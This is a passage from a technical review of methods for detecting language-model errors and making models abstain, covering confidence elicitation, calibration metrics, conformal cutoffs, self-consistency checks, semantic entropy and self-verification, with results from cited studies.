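These results suggest that models respond most reliably to instructions they can follow directly, such as "never abstain", "you may abstain" or, in stronger models, "abstain below 75%". They respond poorly when they must first work out a threshold from the payoffs. A direct test would give the same models the same questions and vary only whether the prompt states the threshold.

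### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer who knows the cost of an error can prompt the model for an answer and a confidence score, then use code to withhold the answer if the score is below L/(1 + L), rather than leave that decision to the model.

Wang and colleagues calculated how applying the threshold in code would have changed the RiskEval results. They divided each score by 1 + L so that results at different penalties could be averaged, and called the result normalised utility. For GPT-5-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, normalised utility would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models would have improved in this setting, by 0.31 to 0.69.

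Yet all ten remained below zero, the score for never answering. If the stated confidences had been accurate, every answer that passed the threshold would have had an expected score of at least zero, so the average should not have been negative. The loss comes from wrong answers to which the models had assigned very high confidence, since at a penalty of 100 each one cancels out 100 right answers. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% and differed from its accuracy by about 58 percentage points on average.

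GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, at −0.004, but it avoided losses mostly by declining to answer. Its average confidence was only 51%, so very few of its answers can have met thresholds of 91% and above.

The same rule worked better where confidence was more accurate. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was off by about 9 points, and the rule raised its normalised utility at high penalties from −0.18 to just above zero. But on GSM8K, where GPT-5-nano was underconfident, the rule slightly lowered its average score because the model withheld correct answers.

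Applying the threshold in code at least guarantees consistency, since raising it can never release an answer that a lower threshold withheld. Code can also correct a model's habitual overconfidence if the developer can measure it on questions with known answers. Moon tried this with the small open models, using the probability they assigned to their own answer being correct. When Moon fitted the correction on the same kinds of questions as the test, the external threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. When the correction was fitted on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied to the more obscure subjects of PopQA, the external threshold did worse than that line at a threshold of 75%.

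## Asking the model how confident it is

A threshold applied in code can only work as well as the confidence figure it uses. Developers can get this figure in several ways, which differ in accuracy, cost and how much access to the model they require.

### Four ways to obtain a figure

The simplest way to find out how confident a model says it is is to ask it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted models for a best guess "and the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". In a variant, the prompt requests the two or four best guesses with a probability for each, and the scaffold keeps the guess with the highest probability.

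The model can also pick a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which code must then convert into a probability. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions, one based on how 123 survey respondents interpreted the phrases and one based on how often the model was right when it used each phrase. The second requires questions with known answers, but it cut ChatGPT's calibration error by more than half on science exam questions.

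Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a measure called P(True). The model first answers, and a second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The scaffold reads the probability the model gives to "True" instead of the option it writes. If the two options have raw scores T and F, then

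P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(T − F)),

so equal scores give 50%.

Finally, the scaffold can read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually averaged so that long answers don't score low just for their length. This measures how predictable the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability of a single answer, so either can score low even when the answer is correct. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the opposite problem, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word is predictable but the claim is false.

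| Method | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few words, or a second call |
| Verbal grade | Text only | The same, plus a conversion table |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or many repeated calls to estimate them | One short call |
| Answer's token probabilities | Token probabilities | None |

The choice of method often depends on whether researchers have access to token probabilities. Zong and colleagues could test these only on Llama 3 8B, because the interfaces for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite didn't support them.

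### Two measures of calibration, worked through

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

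Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 10%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10 points | 1 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.85 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, and the Brier score is 1.70 / 10 = 0.17. A second model that gives the same ten answers and always states 50% has a perfect ECE of 0, because half of its answers are right, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.25. A scaffold can't use the second model's figures to decide which answers to release. With the first model's figures and a cutoff of 50%, it would release five answers, four of them right.

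The Brier score favours the first model because it counts both the gaps between confidence and accuracy and the mixing of right and wrong answers at the same stated confidence. Of the 0.17, the gaps contribute 0.01 (0.10 squared) and the mixing contributes 0.16. The ECE does not measure the mixing, and it also depends on the bins. If one bin held all ten of the first model's answers, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 50%, and the ECE would fall to 0.

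The order of the confidence figures matters most when choosing which answers to release. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.80 for the first model and 0.50, or chance, for the second. In real tests, too, better calibration doesn't always mean better ordering. With GPT-5 mini on PopQA, the I-CALM prompt gave better-calibrated figures than a plain request for confidence (ECE 0.10 against 0.17), but the figures from the plain request separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

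### From token probabilities to stated percentages

Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with models that had only been pretrained, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Those models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions. P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% without examples, but it became reasonably accurate with 20 worked examples in the prompt. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general.

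In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, using figures such as "61%" or words such as "Medium". The figures stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of problem not included in the training.

Tian and colleagues showed that chat models could do something similar without special training. This mattered because training on human feedback tends to make token probabilities overconfident. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 when they estimated its confidence from how often it repeated an answer in ten tries, 0.068 when it stated a probability, and 0.050 when it gave two guesses before stating a probability. For GPT-4, stating a probability reduced the ECE from 0.078 to 0.024. But the stated probabilities were not consistently better for ranking answers by how likely they were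 to be correct. GPT-4's average accuracy across all levels of coverage fell from 0.950 to 0.937.

Xiong and colleagues got worse results on reasoning, law and ethics questions. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and their accuracy was much lower. Xiong and colleagues call the gap between text-only methods and methods with internal access narrow, citing AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.605. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the narrow gap is more a sign that both kinds of method did badly than that text-only methods work well.

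### Where the stated figure comes from

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while answering and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their test relies on the fact that a model's activity at any point in a text can depend only on what came before. If the activity just after the answer already determines the confidence figure, the model must have computed its confidence before it reached the request for it.

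Researchers took the model's activity at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same place after a high-confidence one. The model then reported lower confidence, though the question and answer had not changed. Swapping activity between two high-confidence answers did not produce this shift. In another test, with a short prompt, they stopped the model from drawing directly on the question and answer when it wrote its confidence figure. This changed about 10% of the figures, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break instead changed about 21%. The effects are partial, so retrieving information stored at the line break is probably the main way the model produces its figure, but not the only one.

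The stored assessment is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of token probability explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. The researchers take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the average token probability. Token probabilities also did better than stated confidence in all four models in Kumaran and colleagues' abstention experiment. Some of the variation that token probabilities don't explain may reflect features that have little to do with being right, such as a familiar topic.

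If the model mostly retrieves its confidence figure, rewording the request can change how the model reports its assessment but probably can't add much information to that assessment.

### How calibration varies

Calibration is much worse on harder questions. In the study by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.024 on TriviaQA to 0.201 on science exam questions, and RiskEval found the same pattern in newer models. Stated confidence falls on harder questions, but accuracy falls faster. Calibration measured on easy trivia is therefore a poor guide to calibration on obscure or expert questions.

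Calibration also varies between models, and newer ones are not reliably calibrated. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports expected calibration errors from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for Qwen3-30B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.15, averaged over three test sets.

There is less evidence on whether reasoning improves calibration. Tian and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to reason step by step did not noticeably improve its calibration, whether the reasoning came before the answer or before the confidence figure. ChatGPT in 2023 was not trained to reason at length, so the result may not apply to current models. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found confidence information spread through the reasoning text as well as at the line break. This finding does not show whether longer reasoning makes the confidence figure more accurate. Testing this would require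 running one model at several levels of effort on the same questions.

### Figures bunched near the top

Dai and Wang asked six models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right.

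When a model gives many answers the same confidence score, a cutoff can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Even the strictest cutoff on Gemini's scores would let through every answer marked 100, and about a fifth of those are wrong. To lower that error rate, the developer would need another signal that distinguishes between them.

The researchers then varied the scale. Every model's confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100, and GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made the scores less informative, because the models still gave numbers near 100. On an unusual scale of 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of five. Telling the model to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference.

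The published numbers need independent confirmation, though, because some contradict each other. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions built around common misconceptions, Gemini got 70% right overall. It gave a confidence of 100 to 70% of its answers, and 75% of those were right. It must therefore have given 100 to 58% of its wrong answers, so its AUROC could not exceed 0.64. The ceilings on the other two test sets are lower, yet the paper reports an average of 0.79. For all six models, the gap between the most common confidence score and the accuracy of the answers given that score also grows by exactly 4 points from the first test set to the second, and again from the second to the third. Real measurements would rarely be so regular. The bunching of confidence scores agrees with what Xiong and colleagues saw in older models, but a developer should test the 0-to-20 scale before relying on it.

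### Confidence in an answer already given

Seeing its own answer can make a model more confident in it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first choice or replacing it with "xx". Neither version added any information about the city.

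The model's average confidence in its first choice barely changed when that choice was hidden. When the choice was visible, confidence was 21 points higher than it should have been, and the model never switched answers. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers planted a wrong answer as the model's own in a separate test about odd and even numbers, the model abandoned it about 75% of the time. They measured confidence from token probabilities, so the effect may be larger or smaller when the model states its confidence as a percentage.

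Results from Tian and colleagues support this. ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.068 when it gave its answer and probability together, and 0.131 when a second message asked for the probability. The difference disappeared when the model gave two guesses instead of one. Xiong and colleagues suggest "self-probing", in which a separate chat session receives the question with a "possible answer" and judges how likely that answer is to be correct. The answer no longer appears as the model's own earlier reply, but the model may still assign a high probability to the kind of mistake it tends to make.

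### Misconceptions stated with certainty

A model that has learned a common falsehood may report high confidence because the answer is familiar. GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.350 on TruthfulQA, about 15 times its error on TriviaQA. It chose lower verbal confidence grades on TruthfulQA, but they still overstated its accuracy.

Asking for more guesses lowered ECE on TruthfulQA but didn't identify false answers any better. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE fell to 0.198 and ChatGPT's fell from 0.389 to 0.203, but GPT-4's accuracy across levels of coverage stayed the same and ChatGPT's fell from 0.545 to 0.455. This fits the evidence that a model's internal states barely separate association errors from correct answers, since rescaling confidence can't add a distinction that the underlying signal lacks.

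### Setting a cutoff on labelled questions

A developer can set a confidence cutoff without calibrated figures. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, ranks its answers from most to least confident, and accepts answers down the list until the error rate among the accepted answers reaches the highest acceptable level. The confidence of the last accepted answer becomes the cutoff.

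If the scaffold has to follow different thresholds for different costs, the figures themselves need correcting. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, took P(True) from Qwen3-14B and used 500 labelled TriviaQA questions to fit two numbers, a and b, in

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a(T − F) + b)).

When a is positive, the correction changes the probabilities but keeps the answers in the same order. The scaffold released an answer only if its corrected probability exceeded the threshold, which was 65% in half of the tests and 85% in the other half. On new TriviaQA questions, it answered 20% of the time, and 23% of those answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the same correction scored below zero, which is the score for never answering. A selector that the researchers trained to judge answers did better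 on both sets but still scored below zero on NQ-Open.

The error rate on the labelled questions is only an estimate. If a scaffold releases 200 answers on a fresh labelled set and 10 are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 8.4%. With no errors among m answers, the bound is roughly 3/m, so showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 released answers with no errors. The developer must fix the cutoff before this test, because trying many cutoffs on the same questions and keeping the best one would make the bound too optimistic.

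### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention builds the statistical allowance into the choice of cutoff. The developer picks a tolerated rate α and runs the model on n labelled questions. For each possible cutoff, k is the number of questions on which the system would release a wrong answer. The method uses the lowest cutoff at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 questions and a tolerance of 5%, k can be at most 24. The added 1 counts the next question as one the system gets wrong. If that question comes from the same pool as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to occupy any place among the 501, so the chance of releasing a wrong answer to it is at most 5%. This works with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, but the system will abstain more often if the score is poor. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes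 a version that needs only text access and uses the similarity between several sampled answers as its score.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. As Terven and colleagues point out, this differs from the error rate among answers. If the system answers only 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, 25% of its answers are wrong. A developer who wants to limit the error rate among answers needs a bound like the one in the previous section, calculated from released answers alone.

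The guarantee also assumes that the labelled and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. Random draws from one stable pool satisfy this. The assumption fails if users start asking about other subjects, or if the developer replaces the model without repeating the calibration. The NQ-Open result shows how much a change of questions can matter, although it involved an ordinary correction rather than a conformal one.

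Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the error rate across all questions, not the rate for each kind of question. If a fifth of the questions concern obscure people, a system could release wrong answers to 21% of those and 1% of the rest and still meet the 5% limit overall.

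## Comparing several answers from the same model

A scaffold can ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, instead of asking the model how confident it is. This method needs only the model's text output, but each extra answer requires another call.

### Why invented facts tend to vary

A model normally picks each token at random, favoring more probable tokens. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so its answers barely change and their agreement means little. Consistency checks therefore use higher temperatures, often between 0.5 and 1.

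*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why variation between answers is informative. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentions Messi gives most of the probability to "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so repeated attempts are likely to differ. Answers should therefore match when they state a known fact and conflict when they are invented.

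If a model gives a certain answer with probability q on each separate attempt, the chance that k attempts all produce it is q^k. When a check requires all answers to match, a right answer with a q of 0.9 passes 81% of the time with two attempts and 59% with five. A wrong answer with a q of 0.5 passes 25% and 3% of the time. More attempts catch more errors but also cause more right answers to be withheld, unless the scaffold allows some disagreement. A wrong answer that the model gives every time (q = 1) passes regardless of the number of attempts.

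The attempts also have to be made in separate calls, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it, as Gemma 3 12B did with its first choice of latitude. The second answer would then add little evidence.

### Majority vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, use repeated answers to raise accuracy. Their prompt contains a few problems with step-by-step solutions. The model then solves a new problem 40 times, and code extracts the final answer from each solution and returns the most common one. If the extracted answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises

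Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where each term is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

With PaLM-540B, a large Google model, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution, adjusted for length, made almost no difference on GSM8K (74.1%). The model assigned similar probabilities to its solutions, so the weights did little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

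Voting works well in mathematics because many lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different wrong ones. It can't supply a fact that the model lacks. It also returns an answer every time, even if 40 attempts to recall a birthday produce 40 different dates. For the system to abstain in such cases, a developer has to set a minimum share of the votes for the winning answer. Voting also needs answers that code can recognise as equal, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

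### Checking a passage against other versions

SelfCheckGPT extends the idea to free text. The model writes a passage at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence of the first passage against each new passage, using a prompt that includes the new passage as context and the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A "No" scores 1, a "Yes" scores 0 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's inconsistency score is the average over the 20 passages, so 15 "Yes" answers and 5 "No" answers give a score of 0.25.

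Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, most of them about people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73% of them, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Averaged over settings that caught different shares of the errors, SelfCheckGPT's flags were right 93% of the time, compared with 83% for flags based on GPT-3's average token probability. When they looked only for wholly inaccurate sentences and left out the passages that GPT-3 had entirely made up, SelfCheckGPT's average fell to 53%, compared with 30% for random flags.

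The average passage had eight sentences, so checking it against 20 new passages took about 160 yes-or-no prompts. Most of those prompts added little, since the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and the human ratings of whole passages was 0.78 with 20 new passages and 0.76 with four. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the researchers replaced GPT-3's new passages with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article, so the new passages were a useful substitute for a source but not as good as one.

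### Semantic entropy

Similarity in wording doesn't reliably show whether two answers agree in meaning. "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. But when a model says the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C in one attempt and KRAS G12D in another, the single changed letter makes the second answer wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, take both examples into account by comparing meanings. They sample ten answers and group those that entail each other, meaning that each would have to be true if the other were. GPT-3.5 judges this in both directions, with the question in view. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

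semantic entropy = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ),

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of meaning Cᵢ. The full version works this out from token probabilities. A simpler version, which needs only text, uses the share of the answers in each group. The following invented cases use the simpler version.

| Ten answers to one question | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings of "Paris" | 10 | 0 |
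| Six say 1912, three say 1914, one says 1921 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different dates | Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The middle figure is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23. If the scaffold compared exact wordings, the ten versions of "Paris" would have an entropy of 2.30, as if the model had been guessing. The scaffold declines to answer when the entropy is above a cutoff, which a developer can set using labelled questions.

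Across six open models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True), 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The text-only version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full version. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral that are long out of date, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current models.

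The grouping step can go wrong. Llama 2 70B correctly dated the launch of BSkyB's digital television service to 1998, but some of its answers gave the day and others only the year. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Grouping can also take a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers (*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, 2025). Farquhar and colleagues avoid some comparisons by checking each new answer against only one member of each existing group. Ten answers then take 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison run in both directions.

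### Two answers from frontier models

The simplest version of the check uses two answers. Kalai and colleagues had each of four frontier models answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently. They then gave the same model the question and both answers and had it check whether the answers were consistent. The scaffold returned the first answer if they were consistent and "I don't know" if they were not. The prompts for the results below did not mention any scoring rule.

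Subtracting a model's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers. For GPT-5 without the check, this is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44. The scaffold could only release or withhold the first answer, so the totals also give good estimates of the share of wrong answers it withheld and the share of right answers it released.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check | Error capture | Correct-answer retention |
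|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 68% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 68% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 33% | 92% |

(The instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5, so the exact version is uncertain.)

The check removed about two thirds of the errors made by three models but only a third of Claude's. Even without the check, Claude declined about a third of the questions. Those may have included many of the questions on which its answers would have varied, so that a larger share of its remaining errors were ones it repeats across its answers.

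Whether the scaffold looks like an improvement depends on the scoring. The next table shows each model's score before and after adding the check. The last column comes from the rounded shares above, so it may be off by a few hundredths.

| Model | No penalty (accuracy) | An error loses 1 point | An error loses 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | −0.13 → 0.34 |
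| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | −0.83 → 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | −0.92 → −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.53 → −0.26 |

On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, the check would lower every model's score, but a fairly small penalty for wrong answers would justify using it. With the check, Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the check raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. The other three models break even at smaller penalties. At a penalty of 9, however, all four would score below zero even with the check.

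Stating the scoring rule in the prompt takes much less computation than the check, and at a penalty of 1 it did about as well for Grok and Claude. For GPT-5 the check did better, scoring 0.28 against 0.18. Using both gave every model its highest score, from 0.17 for Claude to 0.55 for Gemini, but the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. With GPT-5, the check raised the score by 0.23 on its own but by only 0.12 when the prompt already stated the rule.

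Kalai and colleagues also tried using the second answer to correct the first. When the prompt said that only right answers would earn credit, the model had to choose the better of its two answers instead of declining. This raised accuracy by only one or two points. A conflict between two answers is good evidence that something is wrong, but often the model can't tell which answer to keep, or neither is right.

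### Reaching the answer by another route

Asking a model the same question in the same words again may reproduce a mistake that the wording encourages. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compare a direct answer with one reached through sub-questions. For example, the model first directly answers "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" It then works through sub-questions about the founding members, their capitals, and which of those capitals is northernmost. If the two final answers conflict, the scaffold returns "I don't know", a method the researchers call disagreement-based abstention.

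The experiment covered nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.1, and 1,433 multi-step questions from six test sets. In one version, the model received all the sub-questions in a single prompt. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate call, without seeing the original question.

The sub-questions themselves helped smaller models a lot. Qwen2.5 72B answered 32% of Bamboogle questions correctly when asked directly and 59% when it had all the sub-questions. Frontier models gained little or nothing. With the single prompt, the change in GPT-5.1's accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +3.2 points. When the model answered the sub-questions separately, its accuracy fell on five of the six sets.

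Comparing answers still helped identify GPT-5.1's errors. The model's two answers conflicted on 35% of the questions in MuSiQue, its hardest set. Of the direct answers that the scaffold withheld, 75% were wrong, compared with 46% of all the model's direct answers.

Madhwal and colleagues compared this with two methods that use less compute. One shows the model its answer and asks, "Are you sure regarding the correctness of your claim?" The other tells the model to say "I don't know" if it isn't sure and adds 15 worked examples. In four of the examples, the response declines to answer a question that the same model had got wrong, and the other 11 give correct answers. The table shows Youden's J for GPT-5.1. For a method that only accepts or rejects answers, J equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

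| Test set | Direct accuracy | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" examples | Sub-questions in one prompt | Sub-questions one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 86% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Bamboogle | 85% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| FRAMES | 72% | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| CRAG | 65% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MuSiQue | 54% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

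Checking for disagreement did much better than both alternatives on four sets and about as well as "Are you sure?" on Mintaka. The exception was CRAG, where the single-prompt version caught only 40% of GPT-5.1's errors and "Are you sure?" was also the better method for both Gemini models. The researchers attribute this to frontier models often giving the same wrong answer by both routes. Asking "Are you sure?" caught some of those errors, and declining to answer whenever either method flagged an answer raised GPT-5.1's score on CRAG to 0.62.

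The paper's main comparison uses F1, which combines the share of wrong answers that were withheld with the share of withheld answers that were wrong. By that measure, disagreement beat "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 combinations of model and test set. But frequent abstention raises F1 when most answers are wrong. Qwen3 8B got only 12% of MuSiQue right, so declining every question would have given an F1 of 0.94, higher than the 0.91 for disagreement. On Youden's J, disagreement barely beat "Are you sure?" in that case, at 0.30 against 0.28. Disagreement had a real advantage for some other models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose J on Bamboogle was 0.82 with disagreement and 0.26 with "Are you sure?"

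The single-prompt version used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 1.3 times for "Are you sure?" and 1.2 times for the worked examples. Most of the extra tokens were in the prompts rather than the models' output.

A comparison with repeated direct answers is closer in token use. The researchers sampled seven answers and declined unless at least four agreed. That rule was too lenient and caught only 5% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue. In a second analysis with four models and three test sets, they varied the number of matching answers required, and the best rule required six or seven. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only frontier model in that analysis, repeated answers had a slightly higher AUROC than disagreement between routes (0.76 against 0.73). With Llama 3.3 70B, their AUROC was much lower (0.65 against 0.81). So it isn't clear that the sub-questions are necessary with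 a frontier model, since repeated sampling used only about 15% more tokens.

The sub-questions were also unusually good. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted some of them, and people checked every set, so a conflict could not come from a badly divided question. A deployed scaffold would have to write its own sub-questions. When Qwen2.5 72B did this, the researchers judged 103 of 120 attempts (86%) valid. They used the hand-checked sub-questions for the abstention tests, so we don't know how the invalid 14% would affect abstention, but some would probably create false conflicts and lead the scaffold to withhold correct answers.

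Conflicts between the direct answer and the sub-question answer were much more useful for deciding when to decline than for correcting errors. Both answers were wrong in 67% of GPT-5.1's conflicts. For example, when asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, the model answered 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² through sub-questions, but the reference answer was 310 km². Only the sub-question answer was right in another 15% of conflicts, and only the direct answer was right in 18%, so always switching to the sub-question answer would lose slightly more right answers than it gained. Declining at every conflict would withhold 82 wrong direct answers for every 18 right ones. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost the same.

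### Errors that repeat

Every method here treats agreement as a sign of knowledge, so they all miss errors that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are. They took each model's most probable answer and 15 more samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. They tested Qwen 2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

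The next table gives the AUROCs of four methods for separating Llama 3.1 8B's correct TriviaQA answers from each kind of error.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy could not detect the repeated errors, because the researchers selected errors where the model's answers did not vary. The other methods also did worse on these errors, which shows that repeated errors look more like right answers than other errors do in the model's probabilities, its judgement of its own answer and its internal activity. A developer who adds a confidence score to a consistency check will therefore catch some of the errors that the check misses, but fewer than the score's average performance suggests.

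*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found the same weakness among answers to which the model assigned an average probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The spread of probability over the alternative tokens did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, so some sign of doubt remained even when the answers did not vary. Measuring that spread requires more access to the model than most commercial interfaces give.

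The SimpleQA experiment gives a rough upper limit on the share of frontier models' errors that are repeated every time. Comparing two answers should miss all such errors, and it missed only 32% of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. At most about a third of their errors were therefore always repeated, and probably fewer, because two answers sometimes match by chance even when a model's errors vary. For Claude Opus 4.5, the limit is about two thirds.

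Those proportions apply to SimpleQA's obscure facts, about which a model knows little and its guesses tend to vary. They may be worse for popular misconceptions and false associations. Huang notes that because a model can repeat these consistently, agreement among its answers is weaker evidence than a match with a reliable outside record. Checking against another model can help catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a self-consistent error.

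## Having the model check its own draft

A list or biography can contain twenty claims, some right and some wrong, so asking the model for several whole answers is an imprecise way to find the errors. A scaffold can instead have the model write one draft and then check the claims in it. This helps only if the model can recognise mistakes it has just made, and researchers disagree about when it can.

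### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) describes the best-known procedure. The procedure has four steps, and one model performs them all. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City.

1. The model writes a draft. Its list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
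2. The model reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
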